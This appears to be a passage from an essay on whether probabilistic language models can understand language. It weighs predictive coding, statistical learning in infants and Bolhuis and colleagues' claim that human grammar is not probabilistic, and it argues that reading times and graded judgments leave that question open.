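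Developers chose the learning objective for language models, but nobody knows what the brain's objective is. Antonello describes how the brain learns as perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience. A leading candidate is predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by correcting their own predictions. Nair and Phillips consider its link to language models "at best" rhetorical, because the models are so unlike real neurons. So a defender who says "you're just a next-word predictor too" is claiming something nobody has established. The claim that people learn from statistical regularities is better supported, because the experiments with babies show it directly.

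The deepest objection comes from Bolhuis and colleagues, who argue that human grammar isn't probabilistic at all. Futrell and Mahowald reply, among other things, that the brain is probabilistic too. That doesn't answer the objection. Neurons are noisy, but so are the transistors in a cash register, which still adds exactly. The brain could likewise be probabilistic at the implementation level and still carry out a grammar that isn't probabilistic.

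Reading times don't settle the question either. As in the bracket grammar, strict rules can come with probabilities, so someone could know a strict grammar and still be slowed down by rare words. Graded judgments are also poor evidence that a rule is graded. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which many people who correctly judged 798 to be even also said it was "less even" than 400. Evenness doesn't come in degrees, and these people presumably knew the rule.

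If Bolhuis and colleagues are right, human grammar isn't probabilistic, and a defender can't use it as an example of a probabilistic system that understands. She would have to use something people clearly do statistically, such as learning words. But the critics would still have to show that a network that outputs probabilities can't contain a strict grammar.
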